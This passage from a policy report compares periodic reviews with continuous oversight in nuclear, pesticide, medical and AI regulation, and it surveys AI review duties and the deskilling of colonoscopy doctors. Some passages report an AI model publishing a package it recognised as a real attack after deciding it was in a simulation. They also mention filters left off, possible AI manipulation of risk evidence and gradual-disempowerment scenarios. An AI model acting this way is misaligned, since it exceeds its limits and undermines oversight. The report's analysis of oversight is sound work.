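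The IAEA accepts continuous oversight in place of a PSR if it has, in the NRC's wording, "appropriate scope, frequency, depth, and rigor". An international review mission in 2010 concluded that the American system met the aims of a PSR, but suggested that the NRC look at the results of other countries' reviews. NRC staff read a sample of summary reports and decided in 2015 that their own oversight would have detected and corrected the plant-specific problems those reports described.

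This is fairly weak evidence, because the staff were judging their own system and already knew what the problems were. Oroville's consultants could probably also have found the weak rock if someone had told them where to look.

### What inspectors saw at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, is a harder test. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside it. Coolant had leaked through the crack, and the boric acid in it had eaten through more than six inches (15 cm) of steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than 1 cm thick, was left there to hold back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

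There had been signs of the leak for years. From 1999, rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of a radiation monitor in the reactor building. By late 2001, staff were changing the filters every day or two instead of every month. They also repeatedly cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers. During a refuelling outage in 2000, they photographed rust-coloured deposits that had run down from the lid, but they restarted the reactor without removing all of them. The plant's total unexplained leakage also rose, but it did not set off an alarm because it stayed well below the limit of one gallon a minute.

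In 2004 the GAO reported that NRC inspectors had known about some of the signs but had not recognised their importance or passed on all they knew. The NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Any system that directs inspectors towards poor results has this weakness. If a plant's figures look good because nobody has recognised a problem, the regulator will give it less attention and be less likely to find the problem.

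Still, continuous oversight eventually led to the discovery. Workers at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found similar cracks in early 2001, and in August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling outage, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but the agency agreed to a shutdown on 16 February instead. According to the GAO, the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision.

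A PSR might not have done better. The reactor started up in 1977, so ten-year reviews would have fallen in about 1987, 1997 and 2007. FirstEnergy's investigators thought the corrosion had lasted at least four years. A review in 1997 would probably have come too early to find much damage, and one in 2007 would have been far too late. But the 1997 reviewers could have asked why managers kept postponing the larger inspection openings around the lid that engineers had proposed in 1990. Those openings would have let workers see and clean the lid properly.

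Davis-Besse mainly needed someone to consider the filters, coolers, deposits and leakage together. The global assessment in a PSR is supposed to make such connections, but Davis-Besse needed someone to make them every few months.

### The ten-year hazard check that the NRC rejected

After the Fukushima accident, an NRC task force published *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011). Its Recommendation 2.2 would have required operators of American plants to confirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years and, if necessary, update their plants' defences.

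The task force had found that protection varied with a plant's age. At some sites, neighbouring reactors had different estimates of the worst possible flood because the NRC had licensed them at different times. The agency had examined the problem before, but only in one-off exercises. It began a review of some of its oldest plants in 1977, before scientists had satellite imaging or Doppler radar. In 1991 it asked every operator to look for vulnerabilities to earthquakes, floods and other external hazards, but it did not verify the results, and operators did not have to report whether they had made the improvements they proposed. Miller and colleagues concluded that the NRC had never used current knowledge to comprehensively re-establish what existing plants should withstand.

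Through continuous oversight, the NRC had noticed part of the problem fairly early. In 2005 its staff opened an inquiry into new evidence that earthquake hazards at some plants in the central and eastern United States were higher than previously thought. But the process set no deadline for acting on that evidence, and the staff were still evaluating it when the tsunami struck Fukushima six years later.

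Recommendation 2.2 then moved slowly through the agency:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | The task force proposes the ten-year check, and an environmental group petitions for it two weeks later |
| October 2011 | NRC staff put it in the third and lowest of three priority groups |
| October 2015 | Staff propose to improve the agency's internal procedures instead of writing a rule |
| February 2016 | The commissioners approve that approach |
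| May 2017 | They approve the detailed plan |
| February 2019 | The NRC publishes its denial of the petition |
| October 2019 | Target date for the replacement process |

The ten-year check had low priority because, according to the NRC's *Staff Assessment and Prioritization of Near-Term Task Force (NTTF) Recommendations*, it depended on Recommendation 2.1, a one-off re-evaluation of the same hazards at every plant. The staff expected that work to take a lot of time from a small number of specialists, such as seismologists and hydrologists. In February 2014, the ten-year check was still in the group with the "least-urgent priority" (Blake 2014, *Nuclear News*).

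When the staff returned to it, they considered writing a rule, leaving things as they were, or improving existing procedures (NRC, *Overview of Proposed Approach to Actively Assess External Hazards*, 2016). A rule would have had to pass the backfitting test, as McCree pointed out for all the remaining proposals (*Proposed Plans for Resolving Open Fukushima Tier 2 and 3 Recommendations*, 2015).

The NRC staff explained their choice in *Recommendation 2.2*, a plan from late 2016. They conceded that the agency had no dedicated process for finding new information about hazards and judging its importance in a systematic and timely way. But they thought NRC specialists could do this continuously, with less work for the agency and the operators than a new rule would require. A ten-year rule would make every operator repeat the reassessment, even at sites where nothing important had changed.

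Under the replacement process, NRC staff keep a digital archive on each site's hazards and meet regularly with earthquake, flood and weather specialists at other agencies. They judge each new finding together with earlier ones. If the combined findings could matter for safety, they refer them to the part of the NRC that can require action. If not, they record why. Munson, Ake and colleagues have described the seismic hazard at every American nuclear plant, which gives staff a fixed benchmark for judging new earthquake data.

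Continuous oversight addresses slow drift in scientific knowledge well, and in one respect it is better than the original proposal, because a discovery made a year after a ten-year check would not have to wait nine years for the next one. The NRC's *Enhancing Reactor Safety Petition for Rulemaking* (2019) says the process meets the aim of Recommendation 2.2 and gives this as the reason for denying the petition.

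However, operators have no deadline for confirming their hazards. They must still identify and evaluate new information, but the NRC will ask them for information or action only once its own staff have shown that a change may be significant. The NRC also sets out the process in internal instructions, which it can alter or neglect more easily than a regulation. If its specialists leave or it cuts their budget, the public may not notice, because no operator will miss a deadline.

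It is also unclear how readily the NRC will act on what the specialists find. In January 2019 the commissioners approved a final rule on the lessons of Fukushima. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* reports that one commissioner, Stephen Burns, said the majority's treatment of the re-evaluated hazards from Recommendation 2.1 would "significantly weaken" the agency's response. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* that operators had re-evaluated their hazards but the NRC had not implemented the second half of the recommendation, which was to update the plants' defences. That dispute was about a one-off re-evaluation, but a ten-year check would have run into the same difficulty, because somebody would still have had to act on its findings.

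### The Energy Department's own ten-year reviews

The Department of Energy already had the rule that the NRC rejected. It regulates safety at its own laboratories and nuclear facilities, which are run mostly by private contractors. In January 1993 it began requiring a review of natural hazards at each site at least every ten years. McDuffie and Hossain (2013), in *Ten Year Reviews of Natural Phenomena Hazard (NPH) Assessments*, offered this requirement as a starting point for the NRC.

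A facility's operator first checks whether data or methods have changed enough to justify a new hazard assessment. If the new assessment shows a greater hazard, the operator works out which structures and equipment would fall short of current design criteria. It then writes a plan to fix them, or justifies leaving them as they are. McDuffie and Hossain admit that this leaves managers a lot of discretion over upgrades, probably more than would be appropriate for a nuclear power plant.

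The department studied how the reviews were working in 2013–14. Most sites reported that their last review had shown a need to update a hazard assessment or carry out a new one (Jasim-Hanif, Sen and colleagues, 2015, *Implementation of Periodic Natural Phenomena Hazards (NPH) Assessment Reviews*). Earthquake assessments needed work most often, followed by those for wind and floods. Where the hazard had increased, sites responded with physical modifications, extra controls or revised safety documents.

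This is some of the better evidence for a fixed date, since the reviews regularly found existing assessments out of date. But an outdated assessment doesn't necessarily mean a building is unsafe, and the sites were reporting on themselves. Some assessments may also have been out of date because the next review was years away and staff saw no reason to update them sooner.

The study also found that the sites' procedures varied widely. Staff complained that they did not know which facilities the rule covered, how thorough to be, or what counted as a "significant" change. The rule was about 20 years old by then, and until 2012 the department had given them very little guidance. If two sites can meet the same deadline with very different amounts of work, meeting it is weak evidence of a thorough review.

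### Europe moves away from fixed renewals

The European Union has been moving in the American direction for several kinds of product:

| Product | Fixed renewal | Change | Stage reached in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Once, after five years | Approval normally unlimited from the start | Parliament and governments provisionally agreed on the wider reform |
| Medical devices | Certificates last at most five years | No maximum, but periodic reviews that depend on risk | Commission proposal |
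| Pesticide ingredients | After up to ten years, then up to every 15 | Unlimited approval for most, with renewals kept for some of the more worrying ones | Commission proposal |

The European Commission's reasons resemble the NRC's. Drug companies must report side effects and submit regular safety updates, so a renewal largely repeats work regulators have already done. The private bodies that certify medical devices have lacked capacity, and some manufacturers have withdrawn products rather than pay to recertify them. For pesticides, the Commission wants authorities to spend less time on routine renewals and more on new products and ingredients that raise concerns.

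The history of medicines and devices gives only weak support for keeping periodic renewals. The French diabetes drug Mediator could damage heart valves, yet it passed several renewals and stayed on sale from 1976 to 2009. Regulators withdrew it after a lung specialist, Irène Frachon, collected evidence from patients. The French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years despite regular outside audits. The auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the silicone before they arrived.

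Pesticide renewals have found much more. Since 2019 the EU has used them to end the approval of several widely used ingredients, including chlorothalonil, chlorpyrifos, mancozeb and flufenacet. With chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, independent scientists did what nobody had done at Oroville and re-derived an old result instead of updating it. They went back to the raw data from a study that the manufacturer had commissioned in the 1990s, and in 2018 they reported signs of harm to the brains of young rats that the study's summary had not mentioned. The European Food Safety Authority took this into account during the renewal and concluded in 2019 that it could not set any safe level of exposure.

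Opponents of the pesticide proposal, such as the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe, argue mainly about the burden of proof. To renew an approval, a manufacturer has to supply up-to-date evidence that its product is safe. If approvals never expire, public authorities will have to find a reason to reopen them, and companies will have less reason to pay for studies that might harm their sales.

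The Commission can reply that it can already review an ingredient at any time, as it did before restricting three neonicotinoid insecticides in 2013 to protect bees. Fixed dates have also not always held. The EU's approval of the weedkiller flufenacet was due to end in 2013, but officials kept extending it because the renewal was unfinished. It lost approval only in 2025. Even so, the pesticide record supports keeping fixed renewal dates, at least for ingredients that people and wildlife are widely exposed to. The case is weaker for medicines because doctors and patients can report many side effects, whereas few people could connect a slow effect on children's brains with a particular pesticide.

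### What each method does better

The best argument for continuous oversight is speed. If a problem arises at a random time between two reviews held ten years apart, the next review is five years away on average, while a resident inspector may see the problem within days. Continuous work also spreads the load on specialists, whereas EDF's engineers had to handle many reviews at once. And the regulator can use new evidence immediately, but a PSR leaves out most information that arrives after its cut-off date.

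The best argument for a fixed date is that it requires somebody to add up the small changes even when everyone thinks the plant is doing well. At Davis-Besse, the owner's good reputation led to fewer questions, but it would not have postponed a review on a fixed schedule. Officials can still postpone such a review for other reasons, but they usually have to do so openly, by changing the date.

Suppose 100 problems arise at a plant over ten years. Inspectors could recognise 80 of them individually, but the other 20 are visible only to someone who considers several small changes together. The table assumes that continuous oversight finds each of the 80 six months after it arises, and that a ten-year review finds everything still present.

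| Method | Problems found | Total time they went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous oversight only | 80 | 40 years, plus the 20 never found |
| Ten-year review only | 100 | 500 years |
| Both | 100 | 140 years |

When a regulator uses both methods, the 80 obvious problems go unnoticed for a total of 40 years (80 × 0.5) and the other 20 for a total of 100 years (20 × 5). The ten-year reviewers also have far less to look for, so they can spend their time on the combinations. In practice neither method would find everything, and if the same people did both jobs, they might miss the same problem twice.

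Continuous oversight and periodic review work best together when the oversight produces the records that the review needs. Jasim-Hanif and colleagues list continuous collection of earthquake, flood and weather data among the good practices at Energy Department sites, because reviewers then have current figures when the ten-year review is due. The American Board of Internal Medicine similarly asks doctors questions every quarter and makes a decision about the certificate after five years.

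Continuous oversight and fixed-date reviews work badly together if inspectors and reviewers leave problems to each other. An inspector may leave an awkward problem for the next ten-year review, and the reviewers may assume that the inspectors would have mentioned anything serious. To prevent this, a regulator could require inspectors to pass on a list of unresolved concerns and reviewers to answer each one in writing.

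The NRC could add a fixed date to its hazard process without adopting a full PSR. Its staff already record new findings about each site and their reasons for not acting on them. Every ten years, they could publish the total change in each plant's hazards since the benchmark, and the operator could explain in public why its defences were still adequate. That would be much cheaper than asking every operator to start again, and people would probably notice if the process lapsed.

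## Which scheduled reviews do AI laws and developers already require?

Most duties in AI law apply only after a specific event, such as when a developer releases a model and must publish a report, or has a serious incident and must notify a government. Since 2025, legislators and companies have also added scheduled reviews, mostly for the largest AI developers. Organisations that use AI have fewer scheduled reviews and can often choose the dates themselves.

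### Yearly reviews in three American states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

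AGORA's text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies.

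SB 53 does not say how thorough the yearly review must be. A developer that makes no changes doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't tell a careful review from a quick rereading.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to bring it closer to California's law, and it has the same yearly review and 30-day rule (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It also creates an office to enforce the law and publish an annual report on AI safety (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). This office can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it might be able to define what a proper yearly review involves.

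Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first of the three laws to make developers hire an independent auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with earlier laws, which rely on documents developers write themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

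These audits are much stronger than a self-review, but they mainly check whether the developer has followed its own framework. A developer that relaxed its framework slightly every year and followed each new version exactly could pass every audit, much as Alaska Airlines could follow its approved greasing schedule while the interval kept growing. The developer would have to publish a reason for each material change, so a critic could compare the first version with the latest, but the law doesn't require the auditor to make that comparison.

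A bad audit does not stop a developer from offering its model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even for the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and bad publicity might cost more.

The Illinois law bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement every year. This is the strictest deadline in the law, but the statement is the least informative document the law requires, since it mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

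The federal government could also prevent some of these reviews. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets two review schedules, one for the developer and one for its models. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, so developers may meet the AI Act's requirements another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce those requirements since August 2026.

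A developer that signs the safety chapter must assess its safety framework at least every 12 months. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it must do so sooner if concerns arise that the framework is inadequate or that the developer isn't following it. The Illinois audit deals mostly with whether a developer follows its framework rather than whether the framework is adequate.

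The developer must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, but it can skip an update if a model's capabilities and the ways the model can act haven't changed. This exception saves work, but an unchanged model may become riskier if hospitals or banks come to rely on it more.

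The code would be hard to apply to that in any case. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says it is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. A hospital's triage tool, for example, is an AI system, even though it may contain such a model.

### What Anthropic's first two reports revealed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reviewed itself on a schedule since before these laws existed. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all publicly available models and some that only employees use. Anthropic must set out the remaining risks, explain why the benefits justify them, and say where its safeguards have departed from what the last report described.

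Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

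The first report appeared in February 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had seen some unpublished material, so its criticism is more informative than one based on the public version alone. But Anthropic's policy does not say what must happen if a reviewer disagrees.

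In its second report, in August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety rating than in February. Eleven months is almost twice the longest interval allowed between reports, so a reliable series of reports should reveal a lapse that long while it is still happening.

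The blog Don't Worry About the Vase was at first sceptical of periodic reports, but its post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) now welcomes them because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The post adds that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst of it. The disclosure shows that a scheduled report can bring out embarrassing facts, but not that preparing the report uncovered them.

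Other problems were discovered outside the scheduled reviews. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, says that Anthropic's models caused several incidents during tests, and that the earliest, in April 2026, went unnoticed for about three months. One model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, so Anthropic's policy did not require the report to include these findings.

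The standard behind the reports is also changing quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The fourth version, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, according to Anthropic's list of changes. The company keeps old versions of the policy public, so readers can check whether a rating changed because of the models or because of the threshold.

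An earlier and larger change came in February 2026. Until then, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now treats its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't promise to meet them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but reviewers can't hold the company to a standard it no longer promises to meet.

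### Public bodies that use AI

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. Since 2023, the department has also had to review its answers "on a scheduled basis" and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The directive does not set the interval, so a department could choose one year or five.

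In a 2024 memo, the US budget office, OMB, required federal agencies to have people review AI systems affecting rights or safety at least once a year, and to test them again in real conditions. The memo that replaced it in April 2025 requires continued monitoring and "periodic" human review, but lets each agency set the schedule. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum requirements unless it grants itself a waiver, which is a stronger penalty than most sanctions for developers.

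A fixed review date can also fail if the organization using an AI tool decides whether the requirement applies. New York City prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found that only 18 had published an audit. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of the others had missed the deadline, because many may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's narrow definition.

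### Do AI laws review themselves?

A law can go out of date even if everyone obeys it. For example, developers may learn to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and California's law would not cover it. From January 2027, the state's technology department must therefore recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

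As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. A critical evaluation may lead the Commission to propose a new law, but it doesn't suspend any part of the current act.

Few AI statutes expire. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which created a state AI office and required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI, was due to end in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure rules in the same session. A federal law from December 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI, but only for five years. If Congress lets that requirement lapse, the public could lose a record that would be useful in later reviews.

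### Should approval of medical AI expire?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence that an AI system can get worse without anyone changing it. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used records from 2003 to build models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients, then tested them on patients from the following nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk fairly well, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem, and its doctors might have treated more and more patients unnecessarily.

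*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) reports a steeper decline in models built to resemble two commercial products that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The worst model initially had a 0.729 chance of ranking a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't. Over about a decade, that chance fell to 0.525, where guessing would score 0.5. The models were reconstructions, so this doesn't show that either product declined as much, and other models in the study held up better.

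Results like these support retesting, and some doctors and lawyers have asked whether regulators should license clinical AI in a similar way to doctors (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*). American clearances for medical software currently have no expiry date. A time-limited licence would make the manufacturer prove regularly that its product still worked.

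A sepsis model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients or record-keeping, so a national retest could miss a local decline. Each hospital could test the model on its own recent patients, though small hospitals may have too few cases to get a clear result.

The EU's AI Act limits how long certificates for high-risk AI remain valid. Once the rules on high-risk AI apply, certificates from outside testing bodies will last up to five years for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and up to four years for other high-risk systems. The testing body must reassess the system before extending its certificate. But for most of those other high-risk uses, including hiring and exam marking, the developer checks its own system and needs no certificate, so this reassessment requirement does not apply.

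### Model, developer or user?

The table compares the main duties. All of them fall due by date, although Canadian departments and American agencies set their own.

| Duty | Interval | What reviewers examine | Yardstick | Who reviews | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3–6 months | Models and safeguards | Anthropic's thresholds and its last report | Anthropic, sometimes with outsiders | Executives decide |
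| EU code, framework | 12 months | Developer's procedures | The code and the developer's framework | Developer, which informs the AI Office | Developer corrects them, and the Commission can step in |
| EU code, model reports | 6 months for the most capable models | Model | Developer's own limits on risk | Developer, which informs the AI Office | More safeguards or restricted use |
| California and New York | 1 year | Developer's framework | Not specified | Developer | Update "as appropriate" |
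| Illinois audit | 1 year, from 2028 | Developer's compliance and controls | The law and the developer's framework | Independent auditor | Published report, possible penalty |
| Canadian directive | Set by the department | One system and its effects | Government questionnaire | Department | Stricter safeguards |
| US budget office memo | Set by the agency | One high-impact use | Minimum requirements | Agency | Fix it, stop using it or grant a waiver |
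| EU AI Act certificates | 4 or 5 years | High-risk system | The act's requirements | Outside testing body | Certificate ends |

Most of these required reviews cover a model, a system or the company that made it. The Canadian and American government rules cover how a public body uses AI, but only one system at a time. A department could run 30 systems, each with a satisfactory assessment, and have nobody left who could handle its cases if several systems failed together.

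None of the duties in the table requires anyone to regularly measure how dependent an institution has become on the AI system it uses. Canada comes closest, since it requires departments to have backup arrangements for systems at the two highest impact levels. But a department can have a written plan to return to manual processing and still lose the staff who know how to do it.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have enough access to sabotage important work. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies and later perhaps in governments. It also warns that AI might eventually do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and reviewers would then have to consider whether the AI had manipulated the evidence. But the policy does not address whether Anthropic's employees could still do the work themselves.

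The reports are also deliberately narrow. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out that the August report covers three catastrophic threats and leaves out others, such as misleading information or mass job displacement. That limit is reasonable for a company that cannot observe its customers' workplaces, but someone else would need to examine what happens there.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, a European law on financial technology, goes further than the AI laws. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to test their plans for computer failures at least once a year. They must also have a plan for leaving any outside supplier that supports a critical function, which could include an AI company. But a bank can pass the test by switching to another supplier's AI, so the test may not show whether its staff could work without AI.

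### Does AI change too fast for yearly dates?

One objection to all these schedules is that a yearly review of AI is out of date almost as soon as it is finished. For example, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5, between the August report's coverage date and its publication.

The delay-time formula used earlier shows when this objection holds. If a fault in a model takes three months on average to cause harm, perfect yearly reviews would come too late for 75% of faults, six-monthly reviews for 57%, and quarterly reviews for 37%. But if an institution loses its skills slowly, with an average delay of five years before harm, yearly reviews would come too late for only 9%. Yearly reviews are therefore fairly good at catching slow drift in the institutions that use AI models, though poor at catching faults in new models, but current AI laws mostly don't examine that drift.

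To catch faster changes, developers can add reviews triggered by events to the scheduled ones. Anthropic promises an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. This trigger is well designed because it compares the new model with the last one analysed, not the last one released, so several small improvements would eventually set it off. California's law requires a new report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but lets each developer explain how it decides what is substantial. A developer that compared each update only with the one before could change a model a great deal without ever making a modification it counted as substantial.

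Shorter intervals also have drawbacks. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Canada planned to review its directive every six months, but in 2023 it changed this to every two years and let its chief information officer call an extra review when needed.

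## How would a scheduled review of an AI-dependent institution work?

An institution is AI-dependent if it could no longer do its work at the needed scale or quality without its AI systems. A hospital, bank or government office could become dependent without anyone deciding that it should, if each department gave a little more work to AI every month. Current AI laws mostly require reviews of models and their developers, so a legislature or regulator would have to add a review of the institution itself.

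### What could drift

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through slow drift, without any AI system seizing power. Organisations would replace human workers and decision-makers with AI because it did the work better, and would then have less reason to serve human interests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar route called "accumulated delegation". Each transfer of a decision to AI may be reasonable, but together the transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change objectives.

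That paper defines permanent disempowerment as people losing both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence alone doesn't meet that definition, so reviewers should check whether an institution could still change course, as well as how much it uses AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise against AI, and thinks the resulting conflict could redirect or reverse the trend. That is plausible for changes people can see, such as mass layoffs, but less so for the number of clerks who can still do a job by hand, because the public has no way of knowing that number.

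*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a blog post presented as rough notes, argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably pursues people's interests. It also suggests that people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, and that a few people gaining power over everyone else is much more likely than everyone losing power.

If the post is right about aligned AI, reviewers shouldn't treat a high AI share as a fault in itself. But people can respond to an emerging problem only if somebody notices it, and a scheduled review would make that more likely. Given the worry about concentrated power, reviewers should probably assess the public's influence separately from the managers'. A minister could keep full control of an AI system while citizens lost any real way to challenge its decisions.

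The table lists six things that could drift in an AI-dependent institution. It is an inference from these arguments, not a published checklist.

| What could drift | What reviewers could measure | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of decisions | Cases that AI decides, plus cases where a person only confirms its answer | On paper, a person may decide every case |
| Overruling | The share of the AI's mistakes that staff correct | A low rate of overruling may mean better AI or less checking |
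| Unaided skill | Speed and accuracy of staff without AI | Staff may prepare for the test |
| Reliance on one supplier | Time and cost of moving to another | Two suppliers may use the same underlying model |
| Means of appeal | How many people appeal and win, and whether a person re-examines the case | People may have stopped appealing because they expect to lose |
| Ability to withdraw the system | Work the institution can do with the AI switched off | A written plan may never have faced a trial |

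Researchers have published some of the parts such a review would need. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude, grades each user's reliance on AI. At the low end of the scale, AI is one tool among many. Further up, the user has difficulty functioning without it. An institution could use a similar scale if it based the grades on tests.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could lose control in steps too subtle to notice until they had already given up their authority. It suggests that longitudinal studies, which measure the same things repeatedly over years, might detect this earlier. It also lists finding the tipping points as a research priority, so reviewers don't yet have a known threshold for how much delegation is too much.

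### Have people lost skill by using AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and doctors who find them more often prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others. The paper compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months after.

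The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the fall, it cut their detection rate by about a fifth within months.

However, the patients had changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors were much busier. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the periods.

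*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections. Nobody had recorded how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas. Neither the average number of adenomas per patient nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would come to depend on it.

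The Polish figures give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the AI gave little help or these patients had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection without AI was also concentrated among five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Some doctors' high early rates may have been due to chance.

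A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
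| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma (Poland) or a polyp of 5 mm or more (Norway)*

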